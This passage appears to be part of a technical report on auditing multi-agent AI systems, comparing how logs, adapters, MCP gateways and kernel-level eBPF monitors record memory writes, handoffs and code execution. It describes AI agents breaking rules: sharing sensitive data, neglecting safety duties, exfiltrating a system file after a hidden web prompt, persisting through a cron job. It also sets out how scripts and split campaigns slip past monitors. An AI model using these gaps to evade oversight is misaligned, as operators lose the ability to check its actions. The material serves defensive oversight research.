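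That history is only as accurate as the incoming spans. Latitude expects each write to contain the whole record as it stands after the change. If an application sends only the sentence it changed, the page will show everything else as deleted. An adapter that copies what the agent submitted can make this mistake without anyone noticing, especially if the memory service merges new information into an existing record.

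A `delete_memory` span without a record identifier means the agent wiped the entire store. If the instrumentation fails to supply the identifier, deleting a single note will look like a full wipe.

Summaries discard information even when the underlying log is complete. Latitude compares each record before and after a session and reports how much text the agent added and removed. If an agent changed an account number, let another agent read it and then changed it back within the same session, the report would show no net change. The list of versions would still contain both writes, but an overseer who watched only the session totals would have no reason to look for them.

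### When the field is filled in wrongly

Instrumentation can also record memories under the wrong scope. The existing CrewAI instrumentation recorded crews, agents, tasks and model calls but not memory, which *feat(crewai): Add GenAI memory operation tracing for unified memory system* (nagkumar91, 2026) proposed to add. The code was meant to determine each memory's scope from an attribute of CrewAI's memory object, but CodeRabbit, an automated code reviewer, reported that the object has no such attribute. When the code can't find the attribute, it defaults to `agent`, so memories that belonged to a user, a session or a whole team would all have been recorded as belonging to a single agent.

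The reviewer found two similar problems. The code recorded the update strategy as `merge` for every write, whatever CrewAI had done. It also missed the content when the developer passed it as a named argument, as in `remember(content="...")`, even with content capture switched on.

The proposal was still open when CodeRabbit reviewed it, so these errors are evidence of how easily an adapter can go wrong, but not of what companies' logs contain. A wrong scope is arguably worse than a missing one, because an overseer who sees a blank may check it, but will probably believe `agent` on a note that the whole payments team can read. The proposal's 11 tests included one for inferring scope, so passing tests don't guarantee that a field is accurate with the real framework.

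### The case against logging memory content

Memory often contains the most personal information an agent has. An assistant may store a user's health problems, family circumstances or political views to give better answers later. Logging each write creates a second copy of that information, possibly with a different retention period and different readers. An early version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* listed privacy first among its reasons for requiring that users be able to turn off the capture of prompts and model output. The privacy argument applies at least as strongly to memory, which an agent keeps for later use.

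A log that keeps every version of a record is useful after an overwrite but creates a privacy problem after a deletion. When a user asks an assistant to forget something, the agent can remove the record from its store, but the text stays in the log unless the operator deletes it there as well.

Reviewers of Microsoft's LangChain middleware argued both sides of this. An automated reviewer warned that omitting the full request and response from the audit trail could hinder an investigation, and recommended adding them with sensitive data removed. A human reviewer found that the code wrote complete tool arguments to its debugging log and asked miyannishar to record only their names, because the values might include passwords or personal data. For a call to `save_note`, the debugging log would then contain the field's name but none of the note's text.

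Redaction is a compromise, but it can remove evidence along with personal data. Microsoft forbids adapters to log raw argument values that match its patterns for personal information, such as email addresses. If the intake agent's note had included the supplier's email address next to the new account number, the rule would have kept the note's text out of the log. Latitude lets developers write their own redaction rules, so a company could remove customers' names and keep account numbers. But it would have to decide in advance which details an investigator will need, and a cautious privacy team would likely remove bank account numbers.

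## Handoffs between agents

In a handoff, one agent passes work straight to another. This is more direct than an intake agent leaving a note that a payments agent might read weeks later, and both agents' actions usually end up in the same trace. An investigator may still be unable to find out what the first agent asked for, or what it allowed the second to do.

### The four parts of a handoff

A handoff has a route (who passes the work to whom), a task, a context and an authority. In the supplier example, the route runs from intake to payments, and the task is to update the supplier's bank details after confirming the account by telephone. The context is the information payments receives with the task, which might be just the new account number or the whole conversation so far. The authority is what payments may do as a result of the handoff, such as changing this supplier's record but no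 other.

Any of these can go wrong while the others are fine. For example, intake could send the right request to the right agent but attach another supplier's confidential contract.

Authority is often the hardest part of a handoff to find in a log, because the handoff may not include it. A payments agent usually has its own credentials, which work no matter who asks it to act. If an intake agent has no permission to change bank details but the payments agent does, the intake agent can bring about the change by asking the payments agent to make it. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The log would show an agent with the correct permissions changing a record, so nothing would look wrong.

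Overseers also want to know the intent behind a handoff, meaning its recorded purpose and any conditions, such as telephoning first. This record is direct evidence of what intake asked payments to do. If it includes the telephone condition and payments ran the script without calling, payments broke that condition, whatever intake's reasons were.

The record is weaker evidence of why the handoff happened. A model writes the stated reason and may leave out what influenced its choice. The sender may also be mistaken. For example, Intake could describe a fraudster's account number as a routine update because it looked like one on the web page.

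Someone may also deliberately hide the real purpose of a handoff. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes a hacking group that split a cyber campaign among sub-agents to get around safeguards. A subtask can look harmless on its own, so a log of such a campaign might contain a plausible purpose for every handoff. An overseer would have to read the subtasks together and compare them with what the agents did.

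### How frameworks represent a handoff

In April 2026, the OpenTelemetry contributor Krishnachaitanyakc listed, for each of five frameworks, the signals that show when an agent has delegated work (*Add gen_ai.agent.invocation.trigger attribute to invoke_agent spans*).

| Framework | Native signal |
|---|---|
| CrewAI | a delegation call that names a co-worker |
| AutoGen | a group chat manager's choice of the next speaker |
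| OpenAI Agents SDK | a handoff object that names the target agent |
| Google ADK | a call to the tool `transfer_to_agent` |
| LangGraph | a `send()` call, or a conditional edge that leads to an agent's node |

An adapter can read some handoffs more easily than others. A tool call has named arguments, so the recipient is probably in a field of its own. A message has a sender and a recipient, but its text may mix the task with the context. When a LangGraph agent follows an edge to another agent's node, the adapter can see the destination, but there may be no written request, because the second agent reads the application's shared state.

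Even the sender of a handoff can be unclear. If the intake agent posts a message in an AutoGen group chat and the manager chooses the payments agent to speak next, the adapter's developer has to decide whether the handoff came from intake or from the manager.

Frameworks also differ in what happens after a handoff. One agent can call another like a function, within its own turn, and wait for the result. The intake agent would then receive a report from the payments agent and could check that it mentions a telephone call. If the intake agent transfers control instead, its part may end before the payments agent starts, and it gets no report on whether the payments agent made the call.

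### What Microsoft's adapters check

Microsoft's adapter contract specifies one check on handoffs in the OpenAI Agents SDK, which is a limit on their number. The adapter raises an error when a run reaches the limit, which is five by default. This helps stop two agents from passing a case back and forth repeatedly. But it would miss a single handoff that leaves out the telephone condition, and it could stop a legitimate case that needs many specialists.

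The contract's other adapters check different things:

- The AutoGen handler can scan each direct message for forbidden text before delivery. If it finds a violation, it drops the message silently and records the violation in the audit log, so intake may carry on as though payments had received the case.
- The Google ADK plugin limits the number of agents' turns, to 20 by default.
- The older LangChain hooks look for calls that seem to start a sub-agent, and limit how deeply agents can run inside one another. The recommended middleware has no equivalent.

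Limits on handoffs, turns and call depth aren't comparable. Suppose an intake agent passes a case to a payments agent, the payments agent sends it back with a question, and the intake agent returns it with the answer. That makes three handoffs but four turns. If the payments agent returned its question as the result of a nested call and the intake agent then called it again, the depth might never exceed one level.

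Adapters may also label equivalent events differently. Google ADK transfers work through a tool, so an adapter that simply reports tool calls will log the transfer as `tool_call`. The OpenAI adapter can log the equivalent event as `handoff`. A search for handoffs would then find the OpenAI transfers but miss all the ADK ones.

### What OpenTelemetry records

OpenTelemetry has an operation called `invoke_agent`, but no version published up to August 2026 has one for a handoff. In the April version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, an `invoke_agent` span can hold the invoked agent's name, identifier, description and version, and a conversation identifier. It has no field for the agent that made the request or for whoever authorised it.

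OpenTelemetry's version 1.41 separated calls to remote agents from calls within the same process and introduced `invoke_workflow`, according to a version history by the database company Greptime (2026). The revised document still did not list handoff as an operation. By August, the agent operations in OpenTelemetry's separate repository for generative AI included planning, as well as creating agents, invoking them and executing tools.

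OpenTelemetry's span therefore identifies the recipient, whereas Microsoft's default handoff record identifies the sender. The next table compares them.

| Part of the handoff | Microsoft's default fields | OpenTelemetry, content capture off | OpenTelemetry, content capture on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | sender only | recipient; sender only by inference | the same, unless a message names the sender |
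| Task | no | no | yes, if a message states it |
| Context | no | no | the messages that the recipient's model received |
| Authority | no | no | only if a message states it |

An investigator can often infer the sender from how spans nest. If the payments agent's span sits inside the intake agent's span, intake probably called payments. But Krishnachaitanyakc points out that nesting shows only that payments ran while intake was running. Payments might have run for an unrelated reason. A handoff can also happen without nesting. If intake transfers control and finishes, the two spans may sit side by side, with only their order to connect them.

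Krishnachaitanyakc proposed a new field with two values, `agent` when another agent triggered the call and `direct` for everything else, including users and scheduled jobs. An operator could then find every delegated call with one search and, for example, add up what those calls cost. An earlier draft had a third value for orchestrators, software that coordinates other agents, but automatic instrumentation couldn't reliably tell an orchestrator from an agent. The proposal was still open in mid-April. The field would record only that an agent delegated the work, not why or on what terms, although Krishnachaitanyakc wrote that it would make intent explicit.

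Turning on content capture recovers much more, but it can log the same messages many times when agents pass on whole conversations. Suppose a case goes through ten handoffs, with 20 new messages before each one, and every handoff record includes the full history. The log will contain 20 + 40 + … + 200 = 1,100 messages, although the agents wrote only 200. Handoff records that pointed to messages already in the log would avoid most of this copying.

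Capturing messages doesn't solve the problem of authority. TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, observes that the conventions identify which software ran, but an auditor also wants to know who authorised it and under what constraints. Several projects have proposed additions to the conventions. One, PlexusOne's *OpenTelemetry Semantic Conventions for Agentic AI*, adds a group of fields for handoffs, but other tools will understand them only if they adopt the same extension.

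The Kubernetes proposal *Observability in Agentic Networking* deals more directly with authority. Kubernetes is an open-source system for running software across many machines. The proposal would attach two identifiers to each request, one for the user who delegated authority and one for the agent acting on it. It would also record which rule allowed or blocked an action, even if that rule was a default refusal.

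In the supplier case, both agents' requests would carry the identifier of the employee who started the job. An overseer could trace the bank change back to that person, but couldn't tell whether the intake agent had asked the payments agent to make the change or only to check the number. The identifiers travel in OpenTelemetry's "baggage", data that accompanies a request but doesn't appear in a span unless the instrumentation copies it there. A gateway could therefore use the employee's identifier to make a decision without recording it for a later investigation.

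### HarnessAudit: one schema for several harnesses

A small schema can support a detailed audit if it keeps the text of messages. HarnessAudit (Liu, Guo and colleagues, May 2026) translates the actions of agents on several harnesses into one format. A harness is the software that runs a model as an agent, giving it tools, routing its messages and controlling when it stops.

The benchmark has 210 tasks in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and software engineering. Each task gives a team of three to seven agents an ordinary request, such as processing a refund. A coordinator receives the request and delegates parts of it to specialists. The risk comes from records and tools that the agents could use but shouldn't. A specialist might open the wrong customer's file or send another agent personal details it doesn't need.

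The researchers wrote rules for each task but hid them from the agents and applied them only after the run. The rules include 11,586 entries on whether an agent in a given role needs a particular tool, and 5,861 of these forbid the tool. Other rules cover which records an agent may open, which agents may communicate, and which kinds of sensitive data each agent may receive.

The main experiment covered ten configurations. Seven ran different models on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. Two others used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and the last used OpenAI's, Codex. The team also compared multi-agent frameworks, including Google ADK and the OpenAI Agents SDK.

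The schema has only two types of action. A `tool_call` record contains the tool's name, arguments and result. A `communication` record contains the sender's role, the recipient and the full message. Both also contain a time, a sequence number, the acting agent's identity and the event's native provenance. For Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, the provenance includes the tool's original name and the file and line of the native log where the adapter found the event.

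The provenance is useful because the adapters change what they translate. They remove prefixes from some tool names and split a broadcast into one message per recipient. An investigator who finds five identical messages can follow the file and line numbers to the native log and see that the agent sent a single broadcast.

The common trace has no record type for delegation. In the versions for Google ADK and the OpenAI Agents SDK, the coordinator calls `delegate_to_agent` with a specialist's name and a task, and the specialist runs inside the coordinator's turn. The trace shows a message to the specialist, the specialist's tool calls and a message back. Software that uses only the record type can't distinguish an assignment from a question, but a reader usually can from the text.

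Simultaneous delegations would be harder to follow. The OpenAI version lets the coordinator delegate several tasks at once. If the coordinator gave two tasks to the same specialist, the tool calls for those tasks could be interleaved, and the schema has no identifier that links each call to its delegation. Mishra and Sharad described this ambiguity for agents with two delegations.

### Who received what

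HarnessAudit checks the sender and recipient of a message against a list of permitted pairs, and searches the message for sensitive data that the recipient shouldn't have, such as a client's Social Security number or a patient's details. The following table gives the average scores for following the rules, where 1 is perfect.

| What the rules cover | Single agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|
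| Use of ordinary tools | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Access to records and other resources | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Which agents communicate | not applicable | 0.84 |
| What agents share | not applicable | 0.58 |

The agents mostly wrote to the right colleagues but often told them too much. They lost 0.42 points for what they shared and 0.16 for whom they contacted, so about 72% of the lost points came from what they shared. A log that kept only senders and recipients would leave out the message content needed to detect this oversharing.

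Each serious violation lowers the score by 0.30 points and each minor one by 0.15, down to a minimum of zero, so the scores aren't percentages of messages. Penalties add up over a task without adjustment for the number of actions, so a team that does more than a single agent has more chances to lose points. This may explain part of the gap between the two columns. The comparison between routing and sharing is safer because both scores come from multi-agent runs.

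No configuration did well overall. The combined score multiplies adherence to the rules by a weighted average of task completion, valid actions and stability under disruption. The best result was 0.41, for Gemini 3.1 Pro on OpenClaw. (The paper's text gives 0.32, but its results table gives 0.41 and its formula gives about 0.41.) Claude Opus 4.6 on Claude Code completed more of its tasks, 0.82 against Gemini's 0.56, but scored 0.29 overall because it broke more rules.

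Every adapter produces the same types of event, which Liu and colleagues argue makes comparisons between frameworks fair. A fair comparison also requires the adapters to capture those events equally completely. The adapters for the coding agents and OpenClaw read log files after the run, while those for Google ADK and the OpenAI Agents SDK record events as they happen. If one method missed more messages, the frameworks recorded that way would look safer. HarnessAudit flags any run with no tool calls and no final answer as a probable logging failure, but that check wouldn't catch a partial loss.

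The audit also depends on knowing what each agent was allowed to do. Liu and colleagues knew because they had written the permissions themselves. A company that copied the schema would have every message and tool call, but it would also need a record of the permissions that applied at the time to judge whether the payments agent exceeded its authority. The search for sensitive data also wouldn't detect that the payments agent had ignored a request to telephone.

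### Who accepted the duty

An overseer may have every message and still not know which agent was responsible for preventing a particular harm. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found that teams of agents often left such duties undone. They compared single agents with teams running on the same model, across five of Anthropic's Claude models.

In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Even a program that treated 27 of those patients, the fewest that would meet the 95% goal, and nobody else would cost (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient. The agents couldn't meet both goals,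 so they had to choose between safety and cost.

In each team, a manager divided the work into eight modules and handed one to each of eight programmers. With Claude Opus 4.7, the share of sepsis cases caught was 36 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for single agents' programs. The gap was 59 points for the more capable Mythos Preview and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

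The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. They used a language model to check whether any agent in the transcripts had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents.

Across the five models, a single agent's safety score was 0.241 higher than a team's on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers controlled for the three behaviours, the difference fell to 0.039, so the behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the original difference. This analysis can't prove that they caused it. The model that labelled the transcripts was given each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support each positive label with a quotation. The behaviours explained the difference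 less well in the recommender task, and the study covered no models from other companies.

The tests of possible remedies give more direct evidence because the researchers changed how the teams worked. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably close the gap, and neither did group chats or reviews. Making one programmer the safety lead, with power to change any file, worked better, though not equally well for every model. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager.

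Srinivasan and colleagues didn't study logging, but two of their teams show what a log of senders and recipients can miss. One team has a safety lead and the other doesn't. In both, the manager hands work to the same eight programmers, so the two logs could be identical. They wouldn't show whether anyone was responsible for the safety of the whole program.

A handoff record needs to state the duty, which agent holds it, and whether that agent accepted it, because a message from the manager shows only that the manager assigned the duty. If a person must approve the assignment, the log also needs to identify that person in a form that reveals later changes. An overseer could then look for duties that no agent has accepted while there is still time to assign them. In the supplier case, a check before `update_supplier.py` ran could have shown that no agent had agreed to telephone the supplier.

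## Code execution

Once `update_supplier.py` starts, an adapter that monitors tool calls gets no new information until the script ends. Meanwhile, the script can open files, contact other computers and start more programs. The common record may show all of this as one call to `run_script`.

### One tool at a time or a whole program

In the basic agent loop, the model requests one named tool at a time, such as `read_customer` for customer 17. Every request passes through the framework, where a hook can observe it.

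A code-writing agent's model instead writes a program, which a runtime executes in full before the model gets the output. The program can call several tools, feed one tool's result into another and repeat a call in a loop without going back to the model. smolagents supports both approaches. According to Hugging Face's *Agents*, the reference page for version 1.26, the default is `CodeAgent`, which writes its tool calls in Python, while `ToolCallingAgent` writes them in JSON.

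A code-writing agent may not need any tools. In *The smolagents version*, Imankulov (2026) built a news reader from a `CodeAgent` with an empty tool list and permission to import `httpx`, a Python library for making web requests. Code that uses the library can fetch a page without calling anything the framework classifies as a tool.

An agent that normally requests one tool at a time can also run scripts it generates if one of its tools is a command shell or a Python interpreter. *Agent-Warden* (2026) points out that an application's trace may omit the operations of these scripts and of any uninstrumented programs they start.

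### A script that reads 200 customer records

Suppose a company asks an agent to add up what its 200 customers owe and send the total to the finance team's server. Each customer has a file. A code-writing agent might run this program:

```python
import json, requests
from reports import prepare

settings = json.load(open("settings.json"))
records = [json.load(open(f"customers/{n}.json")) for n in range(1, 201)]
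requests.post(settings["url"], json=prepare(records))
```

The program gets the server's address from a settings file, loads customer files 1 to 200, and sends that server whatever the company's own `prepare` function makes from them. The next table compares three records of the job. The first column covers an agent that does the same work with a separate tool call for each action.

| | Tool-by-tool agent, common record | Script, common record | Script, operating system's record |
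|---|---|---|---|
| Start the program | no program | 1 `tool_call` to `run_python` | 1 process start |
| Read the customers' files | 200 `tool_call` entries, each with a customer number | none | 200 file openings, each with a path |
| Send the total | 1 `tool_call` to `send_report`, with address and content | none | 1 connection, with the server's numerical address |
| Total | 201 | 1 | 202, plus settings and library files |

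The operating system's record is this detailed only because each customer has a separate file. If the customer records were in a database, the script could fetch all 200 over a single connection, and the operating system might record only that connection and the one to the finance server.

The tool-by-tool record is also incomplete: it contains 200 balances and one total, but no entry shows how the total was calculated, because the model did the addition itself. With the script, an investigator who has the text of `prepare` can check the arithmetic.

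### What limits and lists measure

Under Microsoft's default limit of ten calls, the tool-by-tool agent would stop after ten customers. The script uses only one call. To let the tool-by-tool agent finish, the security team would have to raise the limit to 201. That limit would also let the code-writing agent run 201 programs, enough to read customer files 40,200 times.

The adapter checks the time limit only before an action, so the limit can't stop a script that is already running. Microsoft recommends that adapters also cancel the work through the framework, where the framework allows it.

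Lists of allowed tools restrict an agent by tool name. If the team leaves `send_report` off the list, the tool-by-tool agent can't send anything by that route. The code-writing agent needs only `run_python`, and a list that includes it places no restriction on what the program does. Imankulov's news reader has no tools to list. The closest equivalent in smolagents is the list of Python modules that the agent's code may import, but allowing `httpx` allows requests to any website.

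Code execution also affects content scans. Suppose the team wants to block US Social Security numbers. The CrewAI adapter scans both tool arguments and tool outputs, so it could find a number as soon as `read_customer` returned it. For the script, the scanned argument is program text with no customer data, and the script prints nothing, so the same scan would find nothing even if the script sent out all 200 numbers.

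### Checks before and after the act

Most of Microsoft's recommended hooks let the adapter check a tool call before the tool runs. For example, CrewAI has `before_tool_call` and the OpenAI Agents SDK has `on_tool_start`. The recommended smolagents callback instead runs after each step and checks the step's tool calls and outputs.

How much this delay matters depends on what a step contains. A `ToolCallingAgent` step might be one tool call or a small batch. A `CodeAgent` step is a whole program, so the script would have read all 200 files and sent its message before the check began. The callback could still stop the agent from taking another step.

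The older smolagents method, which Microsoft has deprecated, wraps each tool's `forward` method, the function that does the tool's work. The wrapper lets the adapter refuse a call before the tool runs, even when the call comes from the middle of a program. It covers only registered tools, so it would miss the `open` and `requests.post` calls in the script. Still, a team that switches to the recommended callback loses this earlier check, much as a LangChain team can lose its log of memory writes when it switches to middleware.

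Microsoft also requires the smolagents adapter to have a queue where a person can approve or deny pending tool calls. If the adapter filled that queue only from the callback, the person would be reviewing calls that had already run.

The audit log can hide the difference in timing. Every entry must have a field called `allowed`, which Microsoft defines as whether the action was permitted. Suppose the policy bans `send_report`. When an OpenAI agent requests the tool, the hook blocks the call and the adapter logs `allowed: false`. When a smolagents agent calls the tool from a program, the callback detects the violation after the report has been sent, and also logs `allowed: false`. The two entries can have the same tool name, decision and reason, even though the finance server received a report only in the second case.

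A dashboard that counts these entries as "blocked actions" would be wrong about the smolagents agent. The value `true` is also ambiguous. It means the tool had permission to run, though it may then have failed, if the check came before the action, and that the step finished and the adapter found nothing wrong if the check came after it. An adapter could use the event type to separate these cases, but Microsoft doesn't require it to. A field recording whether the check came before or after the action would remove the ambiguity.

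smolagents does offer a place for an earlier check. Hugging Face lets developers supply their own Python executor, the component that runs the agent's code. A governance layer could put its checks there and inspect each program before running it, although it would then have to judge the program from its text.

### What the code reveals

Putting the full program in the common schema's arguments field would prevent much of the loss, though perhaps not all of it. Hugging Face's smolagents framework already records the program. Each step has a `code_action` field alongside fields for the model's output, tool calls, observations, errors and timing, and the method `return_full_code` joins all the code from a run into one script. An adapter that copied this material would give an investigator far more than the name of an interpreter.

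An investigator who reads the customer script can see that it was written to load every file from 1 to 200, with no filter, and then make one web request. That is easier to see in one line of code than in 200 log entries. A reviewer could also spot a suspicious import or a file path unrelated to the task.

Other facts depend on data that the program reads while it runs:

- The destination is in `settings.json`. If someone changed that file before the run and changed it back afterwards, the code would be the same but the data would have gone elsewhere.
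- The content of the message depends on `prepare`, which is in a separate file. It might return one total or all 200 records.
- The program may not have finished. If file 57 was missing, it would have stopped with an error before sending anything.

An investigator with exact copies of the program, every file it read and the modules it imported could run it again and answer most of these questions, but few logs include all of these. If the arguments field holds only a file name such as `update_supplier.py`, the investigator may not even have the code that ran, because the file may have changed since.

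Printed output can fill some of the gaps. According to Imankulov, a `CodeAgent`'s next observation contains whatever the program prints and its return value. But what gets printed depends on the code the model wrote. The customer script prints nothing, so its observation wouldn't include the destination. Developers can also cap the length of printed output, which may cut off the part an investigator needs.

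The framework's record of a step can also change after the step finishes. Hugging Face's *Manage your agent's memory* includes a callback that reduces costs by removing all but the two most recent steps' screenshots from a web-browsing agent's memory. An adapter that copies each step as it finishes can keep all the screenshots, but one that exports the memory at the end of the run will miss most of them.

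### Watching from the operating system

A program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel (the core of the operating system), to open a file, connect to a server or start another program, whatever language or framework it uses. eBPF, a technology best known from Linux, runs small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel. Engineers can use it to record system calls, and sometimes to block them, without changing the agent.

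Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, used eBPF to record an agent's system calls and its traffic with the language model, which they captured before encryption and after decryption. In one test, they asked a coding agent to download and build a program. The program's instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt, which made the agent read a system file of user accounts and send it to an outside server. Their software merged the 521 recorded events into 37, and a second language model flagged the sequence as inconsistent with the agent's stated task. They point out that an ordinary application log of such an attack might show only a successful call to "execute script".

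In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) replayed 15 fixed actions under several arrangements of controls, with a separate kernel sensor as the reference. Seven of the actions were tool calls, and the other eight were file writes, process starts, direct network connections and access to credentials. One arrangement combined the agent's own permission checks with Microsoft's toolkit, which acted as a gateway between the agent and its tool servers. Another used a control inside the kernel.

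| Arrangement | Tool calls checked, out of 7 | Other actions checked, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's permission checks and Microsoft's gateway | 7 | 0 |
| Kernel-level control | 0 | 7 |

Each arrangement missed everything the other caught. Running both might cover 14 of the 15 actions, although Toyoda and colleagues didn't test that combination. The kernel-level control also killed one process at startup, so it could act while a program was still running, which the smolagents callback can't do. In a third arrangement, a block on outgoing network traffic stopped both direct connections without inspecting any tool call.

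These figures don't estimate how often real agents escape checks. The researchers chose the 15 actions to exercise four of the 15 routes they had identified, and an agent's normal work might use those routes in very different proportions. "Checked" also means only that an action passed through a control, which could still make the wrong decision. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did score decisions and found a similar pattern. Operating-system checks detected 77% of rule violations, compared with 34% to 40% for checks on prompts and tool calls.

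### Cost and blind spots

The overhead of system-level observation varies widely with the method and the workload. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also uses eBPF and follows an agent's influence through files and network connections. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) tests a simpler collector that takes periodic snapshots of running processes and open connections, and is designed to work on Windows and macOS as well as Linux.

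| System | Workload | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | three coding tasks with Claude Code | 0.4% to 4.9% |
| AgentLoupe | three coding tasks with Claude Code | 4.5% to 8.0% |
| ExecWeave, portable collector | three test programs with many file operations | 62% to 409% |

The 409% increase in the last row is so large partly because the test programs were short. That job took about 0.09 seconds without observation and 0.47 seconds with it. Coding agents spend much of their time waiting for a model, so any overhead is a smaller percentage of their total run time. The differences between the eBPF results are hard to interpret because each result is an average of only three or five runs and model response times vary.

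Snapshots can also miss short events. When Wong and Chen ran a process that lasted about 16 milliseconds, their collector detected it in 18 of 30 trials with snapshots every 20 milliseconds, and in none with snapshots every 500 milliseconds. At the slower rate, the collector missed even a process that lasted a quarter of a second more than half the time. The customer script might finish that quickly, so its absence from such a record would be weak evidence that it never ran.

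An eBPF recorder captures activity as it happens rather than at the next snapshot, but it still has to cover the right machine and processes. smolagents can run an agent's code in a cloud sandbox, an isolated environment on another company's computers, and Imankulov's news reader uses this option. A recorder on the developer's own machine would capture the connection to the sandbox but not the files the code opened there.

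Code can also take effect after the agent has stopped. Bao and colleagues tested an agent that added an hourly job to cron, the standard Linux scheduler. The job later opened a connection that gave an attacker control of a command shell. An application log could show the agent installing the job but not the job running. AgentSight would also miss the job running, because it follows only the agent's process and its descendants, and cron had started the job. AgentLoupe traced the connection back to the original request through the files the agent had written, but its developers haven't yet measured how often it makes false links or misses real ones.

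### What system calls leave out

Even a complete list of system calls doesn't show why a program made them. The customer script would open the same 200 files and make one connection whether a manager had asked for the total or a hidden prompt had told the agent to steal the records. Recording the message size as well might distinguish a single total from 200 full records, but the manager could have asked for the full records. Bao and colleagues make the same point about cron, where a new scheduled job can be harmless or malicious depending on the request behind it.

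The kernel's record also doesn't identify the tool or session. In guardscope's comparison, a gateway's record of a file read contains the tool's name and arguments, while the kernel's record contains only the path and process IDs. Matching the two by time is risky when several agents are busy at once, and Wong and Chen warn that a wrong match can lead overseers to blame one agent for another's action. Process IDs may not distinguish the agents either, because an agent and its sub-agent can run in the same process.

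## What MCP traffic shows and what it leaves out

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI applications to reach external tools and data, puts the tool's name and arguments in every tool call. A company can therefore record these calls on their way to the tool, whichever framework the agent runs on. An operating system's records may show that a script connected to a server but not which tool it used there.

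Anthropic created MCP and later donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. By July 2026 developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The protocol is meant to connect programs and has no format for audit records.

### One tool call, step by step

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines three roles. The host is the application that runs the agent. It creates clients, each of which connects to exactly one server. A server offers tools and data, and may run on the host's machine or elsewhere.

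Suppose the company in the supplier example puts its supplier list behind an MCP server with two tools, `get_supplier` and `update_bank_account`. A change of account number then goes as follows:

1. An employee asks the host to process the supplier's new bank details.
2. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns each tool's name, description and expected arguments.
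3. The host shows these to the model, which chooses `update_bank_account` and fills in the arguments.
4. The client sends the server a `tools/call` request.
5. The server changes the supplier list and returns a result, with a flag that marks errors.
6. The host adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues.

The request in step 4 might look like this, with some required fields left out:

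```
POST /mcp
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: update_bank_account
Authorization: Bearer [access token]

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "update_bank_account",
   "arguments": {"supplier": "S-104", "account": "55501234"},
   "_meta": {
     "traceparent": "[trace and span identifiers]",
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
       {"name": "supplier-host", "version": "1.0"}}}}
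```

A gateway is a program that sits between clients and servers, checks each message and forwards it. ContextForge, for example, creates a span for every web request it receives, according to IBM's *OpenTelemetry Integration*. A gateway can observe steps 2, 4 and 5, and can refuse the call in step 4 before it reaches the server. Steps 1, 3 and 6 happen inside the host.

A network gateway will usually miss messages to and from local servers. The host can start one as a process on its own machine and communicate with it through standard input and output (stdio), so the messages never cross the network.

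Since July 2026, requests sent over the web protocol HTTP have had to repeat the method and the tool's name in their headers, as in the example. A gateway can then route or block a call without reading the rest of the message. If the gateway logs only the headers, its log will show a call to `update_bank_account` but not the account number. Server developers can have some arguments copied into headers too, but Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) advises against this for passwords and personal data.

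### What the messages contain

The next table assumes that the gateway logs whole messages.

| Event in the supplier case | What the gateway records |
|---|---|
| The employee makes the request | nothing, unless the host copies it into an argument |
| The intake agent reads the web page with a tool built into its framework | nothing |
| The agent's own code saves the note to memory | nothing |
| The intake agent hands the case to the payments agent inside the framework | nothing |
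| The model decides to change the account | nothing |
| The payments agent calls `update_bank_account` | the server, the tool, the arguments and the result |

Some of these gaps depend on how the company builds its agents. If the intake agent saved its note through an MCP server, the gateway would record the note's text. But the conversation is missing by design, because a server should receive only the information it needs while the full history stays with the host. This protects the employee's privacy when a server belongs to another company, but it also prevents the server from checking whether the account change matches what the employee asked for.

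The result recorded for a call is the server's account of what it did, so "account updated" is good evidence that the server sent that reply but weaker evidence that the database changed. Servers can also label their tools, for example as read-only, but under the specification, clients should not trust those labels unless they trust the server. A rule that allows every tool labeled read-only would therefore depend on the honesty of each server's developer.

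Tool names are unique only within one server, so two servers might both have a tool called `search`. Gateways that combine several servers can add prefixes to tell the tools apart. HarnessAudit's adapters strip such prefixes but keep the raw name. A server's self-reported name doesn't reliably identify it, because two servers may use the same one.

Counting requests can also overstate how many actions the server took. If `update_bank_account` needs a person's confirmation, the server returns an interim result, and the client sends the whole call again with the person's answer and a new request number, so the gateway has two `tools/call` requests for one update. The Model Context Protocol changelog of July 2026 specifies that the client must also send a new request if the connection breaks before the result arrives. The server may already have acted on the first request, so an investigator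 who finds two identical calls can't tell from the requests alone whether the server acted once or twice.

### Tool calls from code

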